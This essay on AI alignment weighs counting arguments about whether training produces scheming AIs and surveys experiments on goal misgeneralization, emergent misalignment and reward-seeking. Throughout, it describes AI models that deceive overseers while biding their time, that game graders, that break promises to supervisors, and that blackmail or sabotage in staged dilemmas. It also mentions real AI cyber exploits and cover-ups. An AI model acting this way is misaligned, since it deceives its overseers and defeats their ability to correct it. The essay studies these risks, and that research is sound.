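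It is much harder to say how often training produces search, because researchers chose cases where they expected to find it. They already knew that the Sokoban design performed better with extra thinking time. Leela learned from the results of a tree search, and Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that were hard to solve by rules of thumb. By contrast, Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than the general procedure one might expect. Ma and Rui's results varied between language models of similar size trained for similar purposes, so a figure for one model would be a poor guide to another.

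Knowing how often trained networks search internally would not tell us how often they have internal goals. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

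## Counting arguments about the goals an AI would acquire

Some people accept that training can produce an AI with goals, and use counting to predict what those goals will be. Most possible goals are not ones that developers would want, so they argue that training will probably produce an unwanted one. Here rarity is a reason to doubt that an AI will acquire good goals, whereas in the search-space argument it is a reason to doubt that an AI will acquire internal goals at all.

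### From all possible minds to those that pass training

An older version starts from "mind design space", the set of all possible minds. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, considers every mind that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that all these minds do something has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a page on an online reference site, makes the same point with a billion yes-or-no design choices. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should generalize over all possible minds. His conclusion is about what is possible and gives no probability that training will produce any particular kind of mind.

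Gyges thinks that Yudkowsky and others later moved from saying that an AI's preferences could differ from ours to saying that they probably would. The evidence includes a warning about a superintelligence with randomly generated preferences, and a statement that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it. Gyges considers this the creationist argument about proteins with a different conclusion, that nobody will find an AI that spares humanity because so many possible AIs would not. But developers start from human data and existing systems rather than drawing minds at random, and they can study those systems before taking the next step.

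This is a good reply to anyone who counts all possible minds, but a pessimist can limit the count to AIs that do well in training. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. An AI with any of these preferences could paint the barn red in training and do something else in a new situation.

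The supplement also offers evidence that does not depend on counting. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet few rush to donate to sperm and egg banks. In an online poll of more than 1,500 people, about half would not pay $1 to have one of their chromosomes placed in each of a million children, although this would be the genetic equivalent of having tens of thousands of children. The pollsters advise against taking the result too seriously, and some respondents may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" who made the offer. Still, human evolution is a real case in which selection produced creatures with goals of their own, though this leaves open how closely evolution resembles gradient descent.

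### The strict and hazy arguments

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith gives the most careful version in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose that training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which its reward depends on its actions. Carlsmith describes four kinds of AI that could score well:

- A "training saint" wants gold coins in the episode, as intended.
- An AI with a misgeneralized goal wants something else that goes closely with getting the coins.
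- A reward seeker wants the reward for the episode.
- A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as paperclips for all time, and collects coins because doing well in training will help it get them later.

The first three need fairly specific goals to score well. A schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, as long as scheming is a good way to get it. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that score well, and other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

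The strict counting argument counts only AIs that already get high reward, so it allows for the fact that training doesn't pick from all possible AIs at random. Similarly, people can build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, because they don't arrange the parts at random. But Carlsmith does not rely on the strict argument, because it assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of the high-reward AIs. Training may favor some of them, just as Bob may eat Mexican food because he likes it better, even if his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

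Training may also need relatively few steps to overcome a large ratio. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. But the halvings would have to favour non-schemers. If schemers and non-schemers behave identically in training, they have the same loss, so any selection between them has to come from inductive bias.

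Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of ways affects the probability but doesn't determine it. For example, an AI might behave well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but nobody gives this possibility much weight, partly because it involves one very specific motive. Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled. *Scheming AIs* puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

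### Indifference between what?

Belrose and Pope answer with their parody argument about overfitting, which wrongly predicts that a network cannot learn addition from examples. They trace the error in both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility an equal chance. Coins and dice give each side an equal chance because people chose or made them to do so. Even a die does not land in every orientation equally often, since it almost never comes to rest on a corner.

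Their examples of the principle's failures include Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. What is the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

| How to draw the chord | When it is longer than a side | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | The second point is on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
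| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | The point is on the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint | The point is inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Each method treats different things as equally likely, and the word "random" doesn't determine which method to use. The same problem arises with Carlsmith's four kinds of AI. Treating scheming and not scheming as equally likely gives a 50% chance of scheming. Treating the four kinds as equally likely gives 25%, which matches Carlsmith's estimate only by coincidence. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, treating all goals as equally likely makes scheming practically certain.

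The 2026 LessWrong post on counting arguments also uses Bertrand's chord, and compares a count of goals to a map. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on the Mercator projection, and describing complicated minds only by their goals may distort their proportions just as badly. One participant objected that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly goals are a tiny fraction of almost any space unless someone builds in specific information to favour them. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. It assumes that a typical space is a good guide to real training, but developers put a great deal of specific information into real training.

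The participant had a better point about refusing to give probabilities. Almost anyone would take a bet on some other world that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares everyone there and costs one cent if it doesn't, so almost anyone has at least a rough probability in mind. The author conceded that counting arguments are some evidence, though weaker the further they are from the details of training. This is a milder claim than Belrose and Pope make in their title, which is that counting arguments provide no evidence.

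In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith likewise argued that the paradoxes don't remove the need to reason under ignorance. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and you know nothing else, it seems sensible to give any particular resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer. Belrose and Pope had not offered another way to handle such cases.

Carlsmith also returned to Bob, whose town now has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should give a substantial probability to his having eaten Chinese food. Now suppose the town has ten cinemas for every golf course, but Bob went golfing last week. Counting leisure venues would have given the wrong answer, but it would be odd to conclude from this with confidence that Bob did not eat Chinese food. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence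 against scheming only if the bias that prevents overfitting also works against schemers. That is not obvious, because a schemer pursues the same goal on its training data and on new data, and in that sense its goal generalizes well.

### A problem that engineers had already solved

One commenter objects that the overfitting comparison relies on a problem that researchers had already solved. Early attempts at training networks presumably failed through overfitting and in other ways, and researchers had to find methods that worked. Their success does not show that expecting trouble beforehand was unreasonable, and nobody yet has a comparable method for preventing scheming.

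Experiments on architecture give this objection some support. Tanh networks with large starting weights generalized badly, as did the network that Teney and colleagues built to have no preference among frequencies. Good generalization therefore depended partly on choices that engineers could have made differently. But the count was still a very poor guide to how hard the problem was, because ordinary design choices were enough to produce good generalization even though acceptable functions made up an extremely small share of those counted.

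Overfitting is also easy to notice. An engineer tests the network on new data, sees the errors and tries something else. A schemer would try to pass such tests. *Scheming AIs* contrasts a schemer with a reward seeker, which developers could expose by openly offering it reward for bad behaviour. A schemer might turn the offer down because it expects to gain more by waiting. So trial and error may not work as well for scheming as it did for overfitting, whatever the number of possible goals.

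In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith is somewhat reassured by how current systems behave outside their training data. If their good behaviour comes from a mix of strange drives, as the barn example suggests, then such mixes can generalize fairly well, and plausibly could in more powerful systems too. This is more direct evidence on the question than a count of goals, although it assumes that today's good behaviour is not faked.

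### Counting programs instead of functions

Alex Turner, who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, accepted its conclusion in 2024 but disagreed about the error. He argued that the counting arguments count functions when they should count settings of the weights. A repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the weight space leads to scheming, allowing for the symmetries of the architecture. Turner thinks that anyone who could do this could probably make fundamental contributions to the theory of deep learning.

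Turner also limits the conclusion to language models after pretraining and light further training from human feedback, which leaves out AIs that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Turner claims only that these arguments give no reason to think alignment is hard, not that alignment is easy.

Hubinger agrees that counting functions fails but says that the serious version of the argument has always counted algorithms. It gives simpler algorithms more weight, for the reason in the exercise about padding a program with comments, so it does not predict overfitting. This weighting also comes from a kind of indifference. If each bit of a program is set by a fair coin toss, a program that needs L particular bits has probability 2⁻ᴸ.

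In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes explains how this could favour schemers. The phrase "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If the program stops after the shorter phrase, the random bits that follow become the goal. An AI that understands its training could get a perfect score with almost any goal, because giving the right answers is a good way to pursue that goal.

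An invented example makes the trade-off clearer. Take two programs with the same knowledge and the same ability to plan:

- The honest program needs 100 more bits to specify the intended goal, so it has a relative weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.
- The scheming program needs c bits for the extra reasoning that leads from its goal to good behaviour. After that it has 100 bits for a goal, and about one setting in 1,000 (2⁻¹⁰) is a goal that motivates scheming. Its relative weight is 2^(−c − 10).

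The ratio of schemers to honest programs is 2^(90 − c). If the extra reasoning takes 30 bits, the ratio is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. If it takes 120 bits, the ratio is 2⁻³⁰, or about one billionth. The weighted count is coherent and, unlike the count of functions, compatible with networks that generalize. But it requires values for c and for the length of the intended goal, and nobody has measured either in a neural network.

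Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect reasoning about abstract programs to apply to neural networks. Hubinger grants that the argument's assumptions could well be wrong, and calls only its basic style of reasoning sound. Sampling experiments give the analogy some support, because they point to a bias towards short descriptions in small networks. But a description that is short for a network may be long for a person, and the share of parameter space a solution occupies only partly determines whether training finds it.

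### The goal slot

The invented example gave both programs a separate place to store a goal. Belrose and Pope think this "goal slot" picture makes counting goals seem reasonable. The philosopher Michael Huemer restricts the principle of indifference to fundamental variables, the ones that explain the others. If an AI had a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursued whatever the slot contained, the goal would explain the behaviour. Under Huemer's restriction, one could then assign equal probability to goals but not to behaviours, so the failure of the overfitting argument would not show that the argument for scheming fails.

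They reject the idea that an AI has a general engine with a slot for any goal. In their view, an AI learns many rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and people may then describe the resulting pattern as a goal. An engine that could serve any goal would also waste capacity, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its actual goal.

Even an explicit internal objective might not control behaviour in the way the idea of a goal slot suggests. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If N were huge, the system would find plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. The chess network Leela is a real example of a gap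 between an internal score and a choice, since it sometimes plays one move when its own estimate of winning is higher after another.

These are good reasons to doubt a clean slot, but scheming may not need one. Carlsmith replies with the example of someone who buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there. The person represents the goal and works out how to reach it, which explains the purchase whatever the brain's architecture. Humans also deceive each other in pursuit of long-term aims without an obvious slot. An AI that reasoned about its aims as well as a strategic human could do the same.

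Belrose and Pope also say that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. One commenter responds by pointing to birth rates, which had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea. Human behaviour serves reproduction much less well in modern conditions than it did in ancestral ones. What people pursue in new conditions turned out to matter a great deal, whether or not they have a goal slot.

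### A short goal and the cost of pursuing it

A simplicity argument for scheming is meant to add the inductive bias that a bare count lacks. The argument is that training favours simple solutions, and that because so many goals can motivate scheming, a schemer can have whichever of those goals is simplest. Hubinger's version compares AIs that differ only in their goals.

Carlsmith estimates how many weights a simpler goal would save. Suppose that a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million weights on average, or a millionth of the total. But a schemer has to represent concepts like honesty and reward to perform well in training, so leaving them out of its goal does not remove them from the network. The goal only has to point to a concept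 that is already there. Fifty bits are enough to pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, which might take about 50 weights.

Whether a saving of 50 bits is tiny or enormous depends on how training rewards simplicity. Fifty is negligible as a share of a trillion weights, but if probability halves with every extra bit, as in Hubinger's weighting, 50 bits change the probability by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A proponent who applies this exponential penalty to the goal must also apply it to the schemer's extra machinery for reasoning.

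Carlsmith lists what that reasoning would involve. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal openly. If it also sabotages work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. If a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in a row for each input, and deciding to play along takes ten, the decision uses 0.1% of its serial computation. Even on the generous estimate, the schemer's goal saves only 0.0001% of the weights, so Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra reasoning outweighs the saving.

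The two percentages measure different things, and Carlsmith calls the calculation very rough. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Both effects could also be too small to matter, since training doesn't remove every 0.1% inefficiency.

Instrumental motives may have a further disadvantage if an AI's goals are not cleanly separate from its skills. Carlsmith imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he will be paid at the end and wants to spend the money on making paperclips. The first is probably better at it, because his tastes and habits all concern bricks. Carlsmith gives this argument little weight for AIs, and notes that people with purely instrumental motives often do very well.

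The simplicity argument also has a strange implication. If training strongly favours the simplest goal that motivates scheming, and the path of training doesn't matter, the result could be an AI that wants to maximize hydrogen even though hydrogen never came up in its training. Carlsmith is sceptical, and notes that in most stories about schemers, their goals are related to their training. But if relevance to training makes a goal simpler for the network, the intended goal and the reward also gain this advantage, because they are the most relevant.

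Belrose and Pope think that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can succeed. This is a reasonable point about what networks learn easily, but it is not decisive, because networks can learn sparse parity, where flipping a single relevant bit reverses the answer.

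### The same standard in both directions

The soundness of a counting argument does not depend on whether one likes its conclusion. If it is a mistake to infer that training won't produce internal goals because most networks lack them, it is also a mistake to infer that training will produce unwanted goals because most goals are unwanted. Someone who rejects the second inference cannot then use the first to argue that schemers are too rare among all networks to worry about.

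Counting only AIs that do well in training fixes one fault, because it compares the right candidates. To get a probability, one also has to estimate how much more readily training reaches some of these AIs than others, and give evidence for the estimate. In his hazy counting argument, Carlsmith claims only that the variety of scheming goals is a reason to take scheming seriously while we don't know which of these AIs training favors. That seems fair, though it cannot support a precise figure or a claim that scheming is the likely outcome.

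The same standard applies to optimistic estimates. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument removes a reason for a high probability but doesn't justify one this low. Moving from Carlsmith's 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) requires evidence that is 333 times as likely if training doesn't produce schemers as if it does. Belrose and Pope's brief remarks on inductive bias are the right kind of evidence, but they don't come close to establishing a factor that large.

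Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues from a specific bias in what networks learn instead of a count of possible goals. If networks tend to learn robust, high-level concepts, goals built from those concepts may extend to longer time horizons than those in training. The plan treats the step from longer horizons to unwanted long-term goals as the most uncertain part of its account of deceptive alignment, its term for an AI that knowingly pursues such a goal and works to disempower people.

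## Training experiments on which goals networks learn

When several goals fit the training data equally well, the loss doesn't show which one a network has learned. Researchers can find out by putting the trained network in a situation where the goals lead to different actions. This tests the inductive bias that a bare counting argument for scheming leaves out.

### A coin that moved

The best-known early experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, rewarding it only for touching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that went for the coin and one that simply ran right would earn the same reward.

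The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

"Ignored" is a slight exaggeration, because the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it and reached it only by chance. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a retrained agent beat its baseline by only 3.63%, and suggests that the agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

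Langosco and colleagues also separately examined the agent's "actor", which selects moves, and its "critic", which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, with no noticeable difference when a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases, away from the place where the critic predicted the most reward. A single training run had produced conflicting substitutes for the intended goal in the actor and the critic.

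When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which letting the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

As with addition, a count would not have predicted this, because an enormous number of policies pursue the coin in those 2% of levels and do something else in new levels. The count doesn't explain the original failure either. Langosco and colleagues suggest that running right was easier to learn, and they expect that substitute goals will generally rely on simpler features than the intended goal or be achieved more often along the way.

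The remedy sometimes required larger changes to the training data. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. The researchers widened the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Either colour or shape could have been the goal in training, so the network's own bias determined which one it followed.

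These agents are small, and "goal" here is a summary of their behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### From bad code to bad character

Language models can acquire a much broader trait than they need to fit their training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

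One control used insecure code again, but this time the user requested it for a computer security class. The broad misalignment disappeared. So insecure code alone was not enough to cause it, and what the code implied about the assistant's intentions seems to have mattered.

A model could have fitted the original data by writing insecure code and leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning doesn't produce this narrow solution. They used other harmful datasets, including one of bad medical advice, and first had to show that a narrow solution existed. They obtained one by adding a penalty to the loss:

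loss = error on the bad medical advice + β × KL divergence from the original model on other topics

The penalty, whose strength is β, applies when training changes the model's answers to non-medical questions. Models trained with the penalty gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, while those trained without it were misaligned in general.

They could then compare the two solutions directly. They did this with very small additions to the model, in the simplest case one trained vector added to its internal signals:

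- **Loss.** The general solution fitted the medical data better.
- **Norm.** The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it achieved a lower loss for an addition of a given size.
- **Stability.** When the researchers perturbed the additions, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster.

The second result helps explain why gradient descent finds the general solution. Suppose a change of size 1 towards general misalignment lowers the loss as much as a change of size 2 towards the narrow solution. Gradient descent will then mostly move the network towards general misalignment, and once it is there, further training on the data will do little to move it away. The third result suggests that the general solution also has the larger local volume.

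This directly measures an inductive bias towards an unwanted trait. It is much better evidence than a count, because the researchers had both solutions and could see which was easier. It also fits Carlsmith's point that a goal can be easy to specify if it refers to a concept the network already has. The general misalignment direction affected the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one did, which suggests that pretraining had already made it important.

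The trait is very different from scheming, though, because these models openly give villainous answers to ordinary questions. The comparison also covers only two solutions in models with a particular pretraining, and different pretraining might make a different solution easier.

### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, such as a program that runs tests on the model's code. A model can score well by doing what users and developers intend, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two strategies look identical.

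Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception and other misbehaviour in AI models, found a way to separate them. They describe it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and at greater length in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). By "reward-seeking" they mean the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they change those beliefs:

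1. Invent a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. For example, the grader likes list comprehensions and users like for-loops, which are two ways of building the same list in the Python language.
2. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents on each preference, in the form of news articles, company memos, academic papers and so on. The documents describe what the grader and users prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model cannot simply imitate them.
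3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the users. An earlier version of the test failed because its documents covered only one authority, and models inferred that the other authorities must agree with it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted comprehensions. The researchers therefore made the users and the grader disagree in the later version.

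They checked the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the authority it was trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. Its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

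Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap rose during the run, though the strength of the trend varied across sets. When the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law, the gaps changed comparatively little. These comparisons are an important control, because if later copies had just been better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

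A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without the tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
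| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and 68 in the late one. The gaps between the rates are more informative than the individual rates, because both sets of documents pushed the early copy's rate well below where it had started, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general.

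The late copy's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Carlsmith would call the first kind of model a reward seeker, while the second might be a schemer. Both get a high score on Højmark and colleagues' measure, so a rising grader gap is not evidence that scheming in particular is rising.

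It is also unclear how general the trend is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning with an automatic grader will have this effect, but it doesn't refute the original result, because o3 is a different model with different training.

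### Why a trait spreads

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more common, and whatever goes along with those answers becomes more common too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its usual form, the equation is

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward + transmission

The first term is selection. The second covers other changes in the trait, as when offspring differ from their parents.

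Suppose that 10% of a model's answers mention the grader. Those answers earn an average reward of 0.6 and the others earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.51. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share that mention the grader becomes 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.51, or about 11.8%. The mention need not cause the higher reward. Longer answers may be right more often and also happen to mention the grader more often, which would make the mention a hitchhiker, a trait that becomes more common because it occurs alongside one that raises reward.

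*Trait Hitchhiking* includes a test on internal features of a model as it learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning. The experimenters held each answer's trait score fixed, which removes the transmission term, and trained for 20 steps. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated which way selection would push it, but not how far. The features also levelled off while the model was still improving at mathematics, so a correlation at the start of training does not reliably indicate the outcome at the end.

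Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in how common a trait is into separate training pressures and quantifies each, so that people can test claims about what training favours. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

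An invented example shows how this could happen. A model trains for 200 steps, divided equally among some number of environments. Each environment has a trick that works only there, and a general strategy, "work out what the grader wants", works in all of them. Each step makes every strategy that works in the current environment 10% stronger. The general strategy starts out a million times weaker than any of the tricks.

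| Environments | Steps that strengthen each trick | Steps that strengthen the general strategy | Final strength of the general strategy relative to a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 28 |

The general strategy gets the same amount of practice in every row, while each trick gets less in each successive row. With four environments, the general strategy has overtaken the tricks despite its very low starting point. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which enough diversity can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when diversity and starting probability are both on logarithmic scales.

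Reward-seeking may be very rare at the start of training, but that can matter less than how many environments reinforce it, which reverses the search-space argument. The same is true of any strategy that works in every environment, including sincerely trying to do what the user asked. If the grader rewards sincere effort just as reliably, the example gives no reason to expect training to favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit.

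### Good conduct that carries over

If data can make an unwanted trait easy to learn, they might do the same for a wanted one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

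They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses by instructing the model to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the new ones it was more likely to discuss its values instead of just passing over the chance to misbehave. Training on the new responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

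Another dataset did as well with only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the large set of dilemmas. In this dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant never has to act. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no special training.

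The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved test scores without a comparable improvement in the audit. A model can fit those dilemmas by learning to resist temptation in that kind of story, and that seems to be roughly what happened. A more general lesson also fits the dilemmas, and the advice data made it easier to learn.

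Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in situations that safety training barely covers, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including in science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. They tried to change those expectations by training models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. With a large enough set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, improvements from constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks aimed at preventing harm.

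The team does not claim to have solved the problem that Højmark and colleagues measured. They say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

Anthropic's own interpretability team gave a less encouraging summary in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is mostly consistent with what Kutasov and colleagues found. Their first attempt generalized poorly, and they had to try many datasets to find ones that worked better. Their results show that broad improvement is possible, but Lindsey's statement suggests that developers don't usually get it.

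Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had broad effects, while training on 10,000 examples of resisting temptation had narrow ones. These results don't establish that bad behaviour generalizes more easily than good behaviour, because the experiments used different models, data and tests. The examples may also differ in how much they imply about the assistant's character. Secretly sabotaging a user's code suggests a bad character, but an assistant with almost any character could refrain from blackmail.

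### Varied data can help or hurt

All of these experiments compare solutions that do about equally well in training, so the score alone does not determine which one the network learns. The papers seem to disagree about whether more varied training helps. In the coin game, a little variety fixed the problem. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of tools to their safety training led to faster improvement on the dilemmas, even though the model never needed the tools. But van der Weij and colleagues predict that variety will favour reward-seeking.

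The effect of new data depends on whether they make the unwanted solution score worse. An agent that runs right loses its reward when the coin is moved, but a reward-seeking model can score just as well in a new coding environment if it can work out what the new grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues make this point themselves, and warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model more about what graders reward.

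This leaves room for disagreement about why *Teaching Claude Why* succeeded. Training on advice and stories may have given the models better values, or it may have given them a better idea of what an evaluator would approve of. Good scores on dilemmas and audits fit both explanations. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished pretraining before the dilemmas were published, so the models could not have read about them, but a model can suspect a test without having seen it before. A more direct check would be to train a model on documents that set the grader against the developer, as Højmark and colleagues did, and then train it on ethical advice.

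None of these studies measures how often deployed systems scheme. The 87% comes from a model without safety training that was fine-tuned on false documents and given a task it could finish only by breaking a promise. The 22% is an average over three staged dilemmas, and the 20% comes from questions the researchers selected. To estimate a rate of scheming in ordinary use from any of these figures, one would need to know how often comparable situations arise and have evidence that the behaviour served a long-term goal. None of the experiments tested for such a goal, and the evidence of internal planning in games and rhymes does not establish one.

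Models also misbehave outside staged tests. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits that Claude and other AIs directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators try to establish what the model was "thinking" because the act alone does not reveal the motive. A model might hide a forbidden action to protect a long-term plan, to get a better score, or out of a learned habit of making its work look finished.
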